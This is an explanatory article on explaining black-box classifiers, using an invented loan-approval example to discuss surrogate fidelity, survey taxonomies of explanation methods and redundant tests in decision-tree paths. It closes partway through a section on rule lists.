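# Explaining black-box classifiers, and whether only rules, decision trees and linear models are interpretable

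## Black-box classifiers and the claim about three kinds of model

Explainable machine learning is a field that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people. Much of it deals with classifiers, which are functions, usually learned from data, that assign each input to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam. Some classifiers are short enough to write on an index card. Others consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can follow how they get from an input to a class, even when they predict well. Researchers call such a model a black box, and they continue to develop new ways to explain one. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that 77% of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed a new method.

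Many of these methods approximate the black box with a simpler model. This helps only if people can read the simpler model, so it matters which models are readable. The widely cited *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the readable ones.

### A loan decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its record for each past borrower lists some features (income, the share of income that goes to debt repayments, the number of late payments in the past year) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm takes these records and returns a function b. For a new applicant with features x, b(x) is either "repay" or "default", and the bank lends if it is "repay".

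According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), b can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary and its owner keeps it secret. If the bank trains a deep neural network, which passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, the bank's own analysts can print out every weight and still not understand the function. If the bank instead buys its scores from a vendor that won't disclose the formula, the analysts can't inspect it, even though it might be quite simple.

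In credit scoring, a model can be secret without being complex. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a kind of linear model, and gives interpretability as a reason. If a lender used such a model but kept the weights secret, its analysts could read the model and its applicants could not. Publishing the weights would solve that problem, but publishing the neural network's weights would help applicants very little. Guidotti and colleagues define the term by complexity, calling b a black box because humans cannot understand the reasoning behind it.

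One way the bank could give its applicants reasons is to keep the neural network and run a separate procedure on it after training, which yields a post-hoc explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out to medical users that such an explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, so it may misrepresent how the model reaches its decisions.

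The bank could also drop the network and train an inherently interpretable model, one whose own form is meant to serve as its explanation. If the bank lends by four printed rules, it can give a refused applicant the rule that applied. Moshkovitz and colleagues' definition of such models requires explicit decision logic that is small enough for humans to handle. Rudin urges using these models for all high-stakes decisions. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying the field's methods, still lists the contrast between the two approaches first among the standard distinctions.

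Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, which here means every applicant and every possible outcome. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the bank turned down one person. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature can matter across the whole model but be irrelevant near a given case, or the reverse.

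### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A common kind of post-hoc explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the outputs of a black box. To get one, the bank runs a set of applicants through the network and fits a simple model to the network's predictions instead of to the real outcomes. Suppose the result is a single rule, c, which predicts default if the applicant has two or more late payments and repayment otherwise. Here are ten invented applicants.

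| Applicant | Late payments | Debt repayments, share of income | What happened | Network b | Surrogate c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | repaid | repay | repay |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | repaid | repay | repay |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | repaid | repay | repay |
| 4 | 0 | 55% | defaulted | default | repay |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | defaulted | default | default |
| 6 | 2 | 45% | defaulted | default | default |
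| 7 | 4 | 50% | defaulted | default | default |
| 8 | 2 | 42% | repaid | default | default |
| 9 | 1 | 20% | defaulted | repay | repay |
| 10 | 0 | 35% | repaid | repay | repay |

Write y for what really happened and n for the number of cases. Then:

accuracy of b = (number of cases where b(x) = y) / n

accuracy of c = (number of cases where c(x) = y) / n

fidelity of c to b = (number of cases where c(x) = b(x)) / n

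Fidelity is calculated like accuracy, but with the black box's answers in place of the true ones. Guidotti and colleagues also allow other scores, such as F1, computed against the black box's answers. The network is wrong about applicants 8 and 9, so its accuracy is 8/10, or 0.8. The surrogate is wrong about applicants 4, 8 and 9, so its accuracy is 0.7. The two models disagree only about applicant 4, so the surrogate's fidelity is 0.9.

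Applicants 8 and 9 raise the surrogate's fidelity even though both models get them wrong, because fidelity measures agreement with the network, including on its mistakes. A model that predicted all ten outcomes correctly would have an accuracy of 1 but a fidelity of only 0.8, so the bank should prefer it for lending but not use it to explain the network. Fidelity and accuracy are still loosely related, because the two models' accuracies can differ only if some of their predictions do. The gap between the accuracies is therefore never more than 1 minus the fidelity. In the table the gap is 0.1, the largest this fidelity allows.

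The 0.9 is an average, so the surrogate can still be wrong about individual applicants. The network rejects applicant 4, who has never paid late, but the surrogate implies that it would accept her. Rudin objects to surrogates for this reason: if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case. Applicant 4 needs a local explanation, which should report her heavy debt repayments if they led the network to reject her.

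A surrogate may match the network's answers but compute them differently, which counting matches can't reveal. How far an explanation reflects the model's computation, beyond matching its outputs, is called its faithfulness. Going by the debt column, a network that ignored late payments and predicted default whenever repayments took 40% or more of income would produce exactly the answers in the table. The late-payment rule would still score 0.9, because in these records the people with heavy debts are mostly the people who pay late. But the rule would be worthless as advice, because a refused applicant who started paying on time would still get the same answer from the network.

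A surrogate that used the debt threshold would reach a fidelity of 1 on these ten cases, but this would not prove it faithful, since the network might be computing something else that coincides with the threshold here. People disagree about how much can be inferred about faithfulness from fidelity. The terminology is also confusing, because Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour near one case, which is fidelity measured over a small neighbourhood.

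### The wording of the claim and the works behind it

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines surrogates as inherently interpretable models that approximate more complex ones. Anyone choosing a form for a surrogate therefore needs some view about which forms people can understand. Guidotti and colleagues state the common view that, in the state of the art, "a small set of existing interpretable models is recognized". They name decision trees, rules and linear models, which they say are "considered easily understandable and interpretable for humans".

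The bank could use any of the three to predict default. A decision tree checks one condition at a time, such as whether the applicant has two or more late payments or whether repayments are above 40% of income, and each result leads to another check or to a prediction. A rule pairs conditions with an outcome, such as "if the applicant has two or more late payments and repayments above 40% of income, predict default." A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts default if the total passes a threshold.

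Both quoted sentences use passive verbs, so we can't tell who recognizes these models or who considers them easy. The survey cites three works at this point, including Freitas's position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), which Guidotti and colleagues describe elsewhere as discussing the advantages and disadvantages of selected models.

Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, report an experiment in which people solved problems using decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional (plain if-then) rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables. The survey's list does not name decision tables, though one could argue that a table is a way of laying out rules. The experiment did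 not test linear models, which are on the list.

In the remaining cited work, Ribeiro and colleagues give linear models, decision trees and falling rule lists (if-then rules ordered by how probable an outcome is) as examples of "potentially interpretable" models. They write that a linear model "may or may not be interpretable", because no user could take in hundreds or thousands of contributing features. They also mention that machine learning practitioners may be able to read small Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, with probabilities attached. So in this work they clearly allow for other kinds of interpretable model, and they don't assume that every model of the listed kinds is interpretable.

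### A report, a guarantee or a limit

The sentence in the survey could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim is largely right as a report of what researchers believed, even if those researchers were mistaken. Lipton had complained two years earlier that many papers proclaim interpretability "axiomatically", with no further argument. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) observe in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that many techniques still rest on the assumption, made "axiomatically", that regression models and decision trees are explainable. Lipton dissented, so the view was never unanimous.

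The claim is false for some very large models if it means that every tree, rule set and linear model is interpretable. Guidotti and colleagues themselves remark that a path through a very deep tree is much harder to follow. Lipton denies that any of the three is intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Merry and colleagues give the example of a linear regression with 10,000 features. Each coefficient is easy to describe as the amount added to the prediction per unit of its feature, but most audiences can't tell why a particular prediction came out as it did from being told that all 10,000 contributions add up. If the bank's linear model used 10,000 features drawn from card transactions, a loan officer would understand it no better than the neural network.

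The remaining and strongest version of the claim is that only rules, decision trees and linear models can be interpretable. The survey doesn't say "only", and its own table counts against that reading. Guidotti and colleagues sort the literature into four explanation problems, one of which is designing models that are interpretable on their own. They list twelve methods under that problem. Seven produce rules, one produces a tree, one reports the contributions of features, and three use prototypes, which are not rules, trees or linear models.

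A prototype is a case that represents a group of similar cases. In the method of Bien and Tibshirani, which the survey describes, an algorithm picks a small number of prototypes for each class and labels other cases by the prototypes near them. With this method, the bank would tell an applicant that her file closely resembles those of two earlier borrowers, both of whom defaulted. That explanation uses no tree, if-then rule or weights. It isn't automatically readable, since the applicant might ask what makes the files similar, and the answer depends on how the method measures distance. One of the three prototype entries is also a poor example because, as Guidotti and colleagues concede, it mainly reconstructs images from a network's internal representations. The other two are sound examples. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues,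 2021), a follow-up survey that shares several authors with the first, again lists three of its four prototype methods for tabular data as intrinsically explainable.

The list of three also has a narrower scope than it first appears, because these models are best suited to tables, where every column already has a meaning. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recognized models cannot be applied directly to images and text. A classifier receives a photograph as a long vector of numbers, and even a short rule about the brightness of pixel 20,117 means nothing to a reader. If the bank wanted to sort scanned letters from its customers, a small decision tree over raw pixels would explain nothing, even though decision trees are on the list. Someone would first have to transform the image into parts that people can name.

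Interpretable alternatives are scarce for data that isn't in tables. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that many modern models, including large language models, have no known form that is interpretable by design, though this doesn't show that such a form is impossible. Merry and colleagues argue that a sparse neural network, one with few connections between its units, could be inherently explainable, because the missing connections divide the network into parts small enough to describe.

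Much depends on what "interpretable" means, and the survey defines it only loosely, as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in terms a human can understand. The survey acknowledges in its conclusion that there is no agreement on what an explanation is. Little has improved since then. Only 11% of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed contained any formal definition of what the explanations were supposed to achieve. Anyone can check a report of opinion by reading the papers, but checking the guarantee or the limit requires a test that a model can fail, such as whether a loan officer with the model on paper can work out its answer for applicant 4 in a reasonable time.

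## How surveys classify explanation methods

Researchers can sort explanation methods by their inputs and outputs even without an agreed definition of "interpretable". Guidotti and colleagues do this for more than fifty methods in a summary table, which lists the problem each method solves, the form its explanation takes, the kind of black box it can explain, and the type of data that black box works on.

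### The four problems

Write b for the black box, such as the bank's neural network, and D for a dataset of records with their true outcomes. In the model explanation problem, the aim is to find a procedure f that turns b and D into a predictor people can understand:

f(b, D) = c_g

The subscript g stands for "global". The predictor c_g must be able to mimic b, and another function, ε_g, must derive a set of readable explanations E from c_g, so that ε_g(c_g) = E. If the bank grows a decision tree that imitates its network, f is the growing procedure, c_g is the tree used as a predictor, and E is the drawing of the tree or the list of rules along its branches. The definition sets no minimum fidelity, so it leaves open whether a surrogate that matches the network for 90% of applicants solves the problem.

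In the outcome explanation problem, the bank needs reasons for just one decision. The procedure now returns a predictor c_l that people only have to understand locally, and the explanation function also takes in the black box and the record x:

f(b, D) = c_l and ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e

Here e is a single explanation, such as the path that applicant 4 follows through a tree. The formula doesn't quite match LIME, one of the best-known methods of this kind. LIME fits a new simple model around each record it explains, so its c_l depends on x, but f in the definition does not take x as an input.

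To solve the inspection problem, one has to produce a picture or text, v, that helps people see how b works or why it returns some predictions more often than others:

f(b, D) = v

One example is a curve of predicted default risk against income. The curve doesn't classify anyone, so the bank can't compute its fidelity.

The transparent box design problem has no b in it. This is the survey's name for building an inherently interpretable model. A learning algorithm L_c takes the data and returns a predictor c that people can understand, either as a whole or one decision at a time:

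L_c(D) = c

The survey's example is an ordinary decision-tree learner. Since c doesn't imitate another model, the bank would check its accuracy but wouldn't need to measure fidelity.

In the summary table by Guidotti and colleagues, 19 of the 22 methods for model explanation return a tree or a set of rules. When researchers needed a readable approximation of a whole model, they nearly always used rules, a decision tree or a linear model. This supports the claim that only these three are interpretable, but only as a description of what researchers do, and Guidotti and colleagues chose which methods to include.

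### Explanators, black boxes and data

Guidotti and colleagues call the form of an explanation its explanator and distinguish eight. Two are decision trees and decision rules. Feature importance, also known as feature attribution, gives each input feature a weight. A saliency mask highlights the parts of an image or text that mainly caused the outcome. Sensitivity analysis measures how uncertainty in the inputs carries over to the output, and a partial dependence plot shows how the output varies with a small number of features. Prototype selection returns a similar example along with the prediction, and neuron activation shows which units of a network respond to an input.

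Linear models have no separate entry in the list because the survey treats their weights as feature importance. The list also mixes explanations that a reader looks at, such as trees, with ways of probing a model, such as sensitivity analysis, whose results could appear as weights or as a plot.

Guidotti and colleagues list four kinds of black box: neural networks; deep neural networks, which have several hidden layers; support vector machines, which separate classes by the boundary with the widest margin; and tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many individually readable decision trees. They label methods that can explain any of these "agnostic". They classify data as tables, images or text, and use "any" for methods that accept all three. They leave out sequences, networks and records of people's movements because none of the methods they reviewed took such data.

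### Reverse engineering and the test for generality

Most methods that start from an existing black box train a readable model on its predictions, as the bank did to get its late-payment rule. Guidotti and colleagues call this reverse engineering. The bank can query the network with real applicants, altered copies of real ones, or invented ones. Inventing applicants gives the bank as much training data as it wants.

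Inventing inputs is particularly risky for images and text, because a change too small for people to notice can change a deep network's answer. Guidotti and colleagues therefore argue that methods for such data should, in theory, avoid completely random alterations, but they say some methods use them anyway.

They count a method as generalizable to any black box if it only queries the black box, even if it was designed for one kind of model. A method that explains a random forest, a kind of tree ensemble, by measuring distances between its trees does not generalize, because a neural network has no trees. The usual terms today are model-agnostic, for a method that needs only inputs and outputs, and model-specific, for one that needs the internals of a particular kind of model.

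Even if a method passes the test, the bank may not be able to use it. Guidotti and colleagues set aside two complications because they found too little work on them. One is whether the user can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions. The other is whether the user knows all the features the black box uses. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor may face both. If it has only the scores of its past applicants, it can't run a method that needs scores for invented applicants.

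### Four methods in the scheme

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from the network's predictions. The tree approximates the whole network, so TREPAN solves the model explanation problem with a decision tree as explanator. Craven and Shavlik designed it for neural networks and tabular data, but it needs only the model's predictions, so it would work just as well on a support vector machine.

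LIME explains single predictions, so it is an outcome explanation method. It fits a simple model near the input, usually a linear one, and shows the user the weights. Guidotti and colleagues therefore record its explanator as feature importance. LIME accepts any black box and any type of data, but they consider it a weakness that the user must first convert the data into a binary format.

Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that counted towards a class. It also explains single outcomes, but it needs access to a deep network's intermediate layers, so it does not meet the criterion for generality.

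A falling rule list might begin "if the applicant has two or more late payments and repayments above 40% of income, the risk of default is 80%", and continue with rules for lower and lower risks. The bank would learn the list directly from its lending records. Because no black box is involved, the problem is transparent box design and the test doesn't apply.

| Method | Problem | Explanator | Black box | Data | Generalizes? |
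| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREPAN | model explanation | decision tree | neural network | tables | yes |
| LIME | outcome explanation | feature importance | any | any | yes |
| Grad-CAM | outcome explanation | saliency mask | deep neural network | images | no |
| Falling rule list | transparent box design | decision rules | none | tables | does not apply |

LIME's entry in the explanator column would be "linear model" if the method were classified by the model it fits instead of by what the user sees.

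### The 1995 taxonomy of rule extraction

The test for generality is much older than the 2018 survey. Since the late 1980s, researchers have derived if-then rules and decision trees from trained neural networks, which is known as rule extraction. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, introduced five dimensions for comparing these methods. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and matched the old dimensions to modern ones.

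Expressive power is the type of rule a method can produce. Besides propositional and oblique rules, the types include m-of-n rules, which apply when at least m of their n conditions hold (for instance, at least two of three warning signs), and fuzzy rules, which use words like "high" and "low" instead of numbers.

Translucency describes how far a method looks inside a neural network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and extract rules that relate its inputs to its outputs. Decompositional methods work with the network's units, which are small elements that sum their inputs and pass on a value. These methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then join them into rules that run from input to output. Eclectic methods examine the units but extract rules between inputs and outputs directly.

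Rule quality has four parts: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. To check consistency, the bank would train its network twice, extract rules each time, and see whether both sets of rules classify new applicants the same way. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe comprehensibility in terms of the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule.

Surveys classify methods by training regime, or portability, which is whether a method works on a network already trained in the ordinary way. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes one that doesn't, because it adds a penalty during training to force the hidden units towards 0 or 1, so that each unit behaves like a logical statement.

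The remaining dimension, complexity, is how much computation the extraction algorithm requires. Duch gives the example of SUBSET, which searches through combinations of a unit's inputs. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so a unit with 20 inputs has more than a million.

Later surveys kept much of this under other names. Guidotti and colleagues state that their generalizable methods are the pedagogical ones. They also describe the methods in the 1995 survey as too dependent on the network to generalize, but this can't be true of all of them, because one of that survey's classes is pedagogical. The later surveys kept accuracy and fidelity unchanged. The eclectic class has no counterpart in the 2018 scheme, where a method either uses the model's internals or doesn't. "Complexity" now usually refers to the effort of understanding an explanation, and Bodria and colleagues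 use running time to measure an algorithm's computational demands. Their stability measure compares the explanations of similar inputs, unlike the older consistency measure, which compares rules from separately trained networks.

The 1995 dimensions don't distinguish an explanation of a whole network from an explanation of one prediction, so El Mekkaoui and colleagues had to add scope to their own version. The vocabulary in the older papers can be confusing, because Craven's 1996 thesis calls pedagogical methods "global" and the others "local". A "local" method in that sense works unit by unit and may still produce rules for the entire network.

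### What the later surveys sort by

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Some group methods by how they extract information from a model, for example by altering its inputs. Others group them by the type of result, such as feature importances or examples. Others use several separate dimensions, and the rest mix all of these approaches. Almost the only distinctions Speith found throughout these papers were between post-hoc explanations and models that are explainable from the start, between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, and between local and global explanations.

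Gilpin and colleagues (2018) concentrate on deep networks. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), they divide explanation methods into three groups: processing, representation and explanation-producing. Processing methods explain how a network gets from an input to an output, and representation methods explain what its parts encode. Explanation-producing systems are networks designed to explain themselves. TREPAN, LIME and Grad-CAM would all count as processing methods, so the scheme groups together three methods that Guidotti and colleagues separate.

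Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) use the mixed approach. They first set aside the models that people can understand directly, then divide post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. They sort these methods into explanation by simplification (their term for surrogates), feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation, with some extra categories for model-specific methods. Speith objects that a diagram showing these four side by side suggests they exclude each other. LIME plausibly belongs to all four, since it fits a simplified model, reports feature relevance, can display it as a picture and explains one prediction.

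*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, by Vilone and Longo (2021), emphasizes what the user receives: numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. According to Speith, the reason is that different people need different formats. For example, Vilone and Longo think numbers suit experts better than laypeople.

Bodria and colleagues reorganized the 2018 taxonomy by data type in a 2021 preprint, published in a journal in 2023. For tables they list rules and feature importance. For images they list saliency maps and concept attribution, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes for "zebra". For text they list highlighted sentences and attention scores. Prototypes and counterfactuals appear under all three types. A counterfactual is an input similar to the one being explained that gets a different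 prediction. Rules appear only under tables, which fits the earlier observation that rules, decision trees and linear models suit tabular data best.

Among the newest surveys, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) keeps the three common distinctions and extends the coverage to large language models. It still names rule sets, decision trees and linear models as the most interpretable family, but it also counts generalized additive models (which add up one curve per feature) and Bayesian networks as inherently interpretable. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed symbolic explanation of deep networks from January 2017 to June 2025. They divide it into extracting knowledge from networks, injecting knowledge into them, and hybrid designs, which makes the old subject of rule extraction a main branch again.

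### Where the surveys disagree

Many disagreements between taxonomies are only about terminology. Speith found LIME classified as a "surrogate model", an "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance" in different taxonomies. The first two terms mean the same thing, and the third describes the weights taken from LIME's surrogate model.

The surveys' classifications of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are harder to reconcile. Both methods score how much each input feature contributed to a network's output. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, but Samek and Müller place integrated gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the model's structure. Both placements of integrated gradients are defensible, because the method computes gradients at a series of altered inputs. Guidotti and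 colleagues classify integrated gradients as inspection by sensitivity analysis, although scores for one prediction look like an outcome explanation.

Two surveys that share several authors classify TREPAN differently. Guidotti and colleagues mark it as generalizable, but Bodria and colleagues, in the later survey, mark it as model-specific. The earlier label is correct by that survey's own test, since TREPAN only queries the network. Bodria and colleagues also mark layer-wise relevance propagation as model-agnostic, even though it passes a prediction's score back through a network's layers and so can't work without them. If the bank can query its vendor's model freely but can't look inside, an analyst who searched the later table for model-agnostic methods would find layer-wise relevance propagation, which the bank can't use, and miss TREPAN, which it can.

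Surveys disagree about which models need explaining. Guidotti and colleagues list generalized additive models among the tools for explaining black boxes, and note that these models count as the gold standard of intelligibility when each curve depends on a single feature. Yet they leave these models off their list of recognized interpretable models, where Mumuni and Mumuni would include them. Surveys also differ on attention weights, which a network computes to set how much each part of its input counts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* treats them as intrinsic because they are part of the model's own computation, but Guidotti and colleagues place an attention-based image captioner under outcome explanation, among the methods for opening a black box.

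A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named and then derives the class from those concepts. Some authors call such models inherently interpretable. Mumuni and Mumuni object that designers had to intervene to make them explainable, whereas a linear model needs no intervention.

### Rudin's objection to surveys

Rudin thinks interpretability depends too much on the domain for anyone to review it as one subject. A lender may want a credit score that never improves after another late payment, a constraint that is of no use to a radiologist. If "interpretable" means different things in different fields, a survey of all of them compares things that have little in common.

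*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) examined 30 surveys that together cover over 100 algorithms, and found that about 82% of the algorithms appear in fewer than five of the surveys. A newcomer who reads only one survey will therefore miss much of what the others contain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) criticizes existing surveys for either covering only one family of methods or putting breadth first.

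Still, by several of the criteria that surveys use, a method falls into the same category in every domain. Grad-CAM, for example, needs access to a network's intermediate layers whatever the images show. The pathology review applies the general distinctions of stage, model access and scope to a single medical specialty, and finds that most methods there are post-hoc, model-specific and local. A pathologist who wants to explain a model's behaviour across many patients therefore has few methods to choose from.

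Rudin's objection is stronger when surveys judge what people will understand. *GFGE* gives the example of LIME scores for latent features, which are quantities constructed inside a model. Such an explanation is correctly labeled "local" and "post-hoc", but the user can't tell what the features stand for. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that few of the works they reviewed consider the user's expertise, and that none reports real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

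## How rules, trees and linear models are read, and when they become unreadable

Whether people can understand a model depends partly on how much work it takes to read. That work differs between decision trees, rules and linear models, and following one prediction usually takes much less work than reading the whole model.

### Paths in a decision tree

Suppose the bank expects an applicant to default if she has both heavy debts and late payments, or if she has a past bankruptcy. Let x1 be 1 if debt repayments take more than 40% of her income, x2 be 1 if she has two or more late payments, and x3 be 1 if she has a past bankruptcy. Otherwise each is 0. The bank then predicts default whenever this is true:

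(x1 and x2) or x3

One decision tree for this checks x1 first, then x2 if it still matters, then x3. To read a prediction, a loan officer starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each check until reaching a leaf, an end point that gives the class. People usually treat this path of checks as the explanation. To read the whole tree, the officer has to go through all five paths.

| Path | Prediction | Conditions that would be enough |
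| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | default | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | default | x3 = 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | repay | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 1 | default | x3 = 1 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | repay | x1 = 0, x3 = 0 |

Three of the five paths contain a test that their prediction doesn't need. An applicant with heavy debts, no late payments and a bankruptcy follows a path with three tests, but the bankruptcy alone is enough for the bank to predict default. Paying off her debts would only move her to the path x1 = 0, x3 = 1, which also ends in default, but she may think it would help if the bank gives her the path as its reason.

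Starting with another feature doesn't solve the problem. The formula treats x1 and x2 alike, so a tree that starts with x2 has the same fault. If the tree starts with x3, bankrupt applicants follow a path with a single test. But someone with heavy debts, late payments and no bankruptcy follows the path x3 = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 1, where the test of x3 is unnecessary.

No tree can avoid this, because the bank has two separate reasons for predicting default and both can apply to the same person. A tree sends each applicant down exactly one path. If the paths to default were just "x1 = 1, x2 = 1" and "x3 = 1", an applicant with all three problems would fit both. At least one path therefore needs an extra test so that no applicant fits both.

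### How common redundant tests are

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that a tree has no redundant tests only if every path is a minimal sufficient reason, meaning that dropping any condition could change the prediction. They expect very few trees to meet this standard in practice.

They also proved that nearly the whole path can be redundant. Suppose the bank predicts default if an applicant shows any of m warning signs. Whatever order the tree checks them in, one path goes through m − 1 absent signs before it reaches the last one, which is present. That path has m tests, although the last alone is enough to predict default. This is true even of the smallest possible tree, so a better learning algorithm can't remove the redundancy.

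Izza and colleagues used a commercial tool, Interpretable AI, to train trees with a maximum depth of six. In their published results for 30 datasets, the share of paths with a redundant feature ranges from 0 to 86%. In the tree for a lending dataset, 73% of the 23 paths had a redundant feature, and an average of 25% of the features on those paths were unnecessary. Trees that other researchers had published as optimal and sparse did no better, with 55% to 75% of their paths redundant. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe positions and has a path that checks five squares when two would be enough. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found a redundant path even in a textbook tree with only two features and three paths.

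Some large trees have almost no redundancy. Izza and colleagues report none in a tree with 61 paths that recognizes handwritten digits. This may be because there are ten digits. A test is redundant only if the cases on its other side would get the same class anyway, which is less common when there are many classes. Consistent with this, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found a moderate tendency for such redundancy to fall as the number of classes rises. They found it in 175 of 196 classification trees from the scikit-learn library, where on average it affected a third of the conditions.

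Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. This conclusion depends heavily on that definition. A path with redundant tests is still correct, guarantees the prediction, and describes exactly how the tree reached it. An officer can follow five checks even when two would be enough. Redundant tests do harm when someone assumes that every condition on the path caused the decision, as the bankrupt applicant might.

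Removing redundant tests also takes little computation. A program drops each test in turn and checks whether the remaining tests still rule out every path to a different class. If they don't, it puts the test back. On the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, it can drop x1 and x2 but must keep x3, because every path to "repay" requires x3 = 0. The bank would then need a separate procedure to explain a model that was meant to be its own explanation.

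### Many trees for one classifier

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, a group that includes Rudin, accept that paths contain redundant tests and propose a different remedy. They rewrite the whole tree once, as a minimal set of sufficient conditions for each class. For the bank this gives:

default: (x1 and x2) or x3

repay: (not x1 and not x3) or (not x2 and not x3)

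Explanations taken from this form contain no redundant conditions. The form also drops the order of the tests, which is often arbitrary. On COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest after prison, McTavish and colleagues collected all trees of depth three or less that scored within 0.02 of the best. They found 12,785 trees on average but only 2,135 different classifiers, because many of the trees were different ways of drawing the same classifier.

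The order of the tests in a decision tree can affect what people conclude from it. Suppose the outcome is positive only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and each feature is 1 half the time. A standard importance score, based on how well each test separates the classes, gives the feature tested second twice the importance of the feature tested first. Swapping the order reverses the scores without changing any predictions.

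Order also matters when information is missing. An officer who doesn't know an applicant's debts can't get past the first test of the x1-first tree, even if he knows about a bankruptcy that would decide the classification. When McTavish and colleagues deleted each feature value with probability one half, their form could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree's paths could.

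However, a minimal form may leave out valid reasons. If the bank predicted default for "(x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3)", then x2 and x3 together would also guarantee that prediction, whatever the applicant's debts. This third reason is redundant in the formula, so an applicant might never hear it. McTavish and colleagues use a longer form when they want to list every reason.

In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) objected to how the minimal form is computed. For some trees, the time and memory required grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Equivalent trees may also get different minimal forms if the program breaks ties inconsistently. They give algorithms that answer the same questions directly from the tree in polynomial time. The speed matters less for trees small enough for a person to read, and neither side disputes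 that the paths are redundant.

### Rule sets, rule lists and m-of-n rules

The rewritten tree is a rule set. To read a prediction, the officer looks for a rule that fires, meaning that all its conditions hold. Because these rules come from a tree, at least one fires for every applicant and they never contradict each other. When an algorithm learns rules directly from data, some applicants may match no rule, and others may match rules that contradict each other.

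Suppose one rule predicts that applicants with two or more late payments will default, and another predicts that applicants earning more than €60,000 will repay. The rules conflict for an applicant who meets both conditions, so the bank needs a way to choose between them, such as following the rule that was right more often for past borrowers. A loan officer explaining the decision then has to mention both rules and how the bank chose between them. The bank also needs a fallback rule for applicants who meet neither condition.

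Siala and colleagues measured how often two rules with different predictions could both fire on the same input. This was possible for about half of such pairs in rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, and for 99% in sets from another tool, Boomer. Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it gains accuracy by combining many of them, so a single rule seldom explains a prediction. The Orange sets averaged 175 rules with only two or three conditions each. Short rules are easy to read, but more inputs satisfy them, so they conflict more often.

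A rule learner can check its training records for conflicts between rules, but a new applicant may still match rules that give different predictions. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) say they know of no method that guarantees both that rules never conflict and that every possible input gets a prediction.

Putting the rules in order removes the conflicts, because the first rule that fires decides. The bank might use this list:

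1. If the applicant has a past bankruptcy, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if she has a guarantor, predict repayment.
3. Otherwise, if she has two or more late payments, predict default.
4. Otherwise, predict repayment.

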